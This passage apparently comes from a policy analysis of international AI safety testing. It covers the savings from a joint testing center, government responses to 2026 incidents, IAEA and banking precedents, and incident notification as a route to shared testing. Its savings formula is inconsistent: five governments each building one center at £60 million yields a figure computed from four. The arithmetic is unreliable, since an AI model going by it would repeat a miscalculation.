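The financial effect runs in the other direction, however. Pooling saved little in 2024 because so few countries had full testing facilities. If a disaster led five governments to build one each, at £60 million a year, the earlier formula with £10 million for coordination would give a saving of

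4 × £60 million − £10 million = £230 million a year

If governments each responded to a major incident on their own, finance ministries might ask why they were paying for the same tests five times. These separate responses could make a joint center more worthwhile but also politically harder to set up.

The better reply to the skeptics is that the harm in 2026 was small. The Australian breach exposed no personal information, while Chernobyl forced more than 100,000 people from their homes within weeks. Even so, the 2026 incidents had some effect. In February the White House rejected global governance of AI altogether, but by November it had demanded incident reports, opened a channel to China and sent its treasury secretary to a meeting on AI safety in Paris.

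Governments also take longer to set up institutions than to issue statements. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and joint bank supervision began six years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The lack of a joint testing center five months after the Hugging Face hack is therefore weak evidence about what governments will do by 2030, though it is better evidence about how they respond at first.

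A larger disaster would probably lead to notification duties within months and to bigger national institutes within a year or two, because governments can adopt both quickly without revealing their own methods. A joint center might follow, but that would depend heavily on the kind of disaster and on the United States. If the harm fell mainly on other countries, Washington could offer them warnings and compensation without sharing its tests. If a foreign or open-weight model harmed Americans too, the administration would have more reason to want other countries' testers and data.

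Advocates of an international testing center can draft a plan before a major incident happens. If the draft settled contributions, voting, security and access to models, it would have a chance of adoption in the months after an incident that a mere idea on a summit agenda would not. Britain could circulate such a draft through the Network or the G20 without committing anyone to adopt it.

Notification could also lead to shared testing, though more slowly. Whoever receives incident reports needs staff who can judge whether a report is serious. For AI, that would often mean running the model again to see whether it repeats the behaviour. A small team that did this for several governments would already be testing jointly, at first only on models that had caused trouble. The nuclear precedent is only mildly encouraging. The IAEA has received accident reports under the 1986 convention for 40 years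 and runs a permanent emergency center, but its members have never let it inspect their reactors for safety without an invitation.
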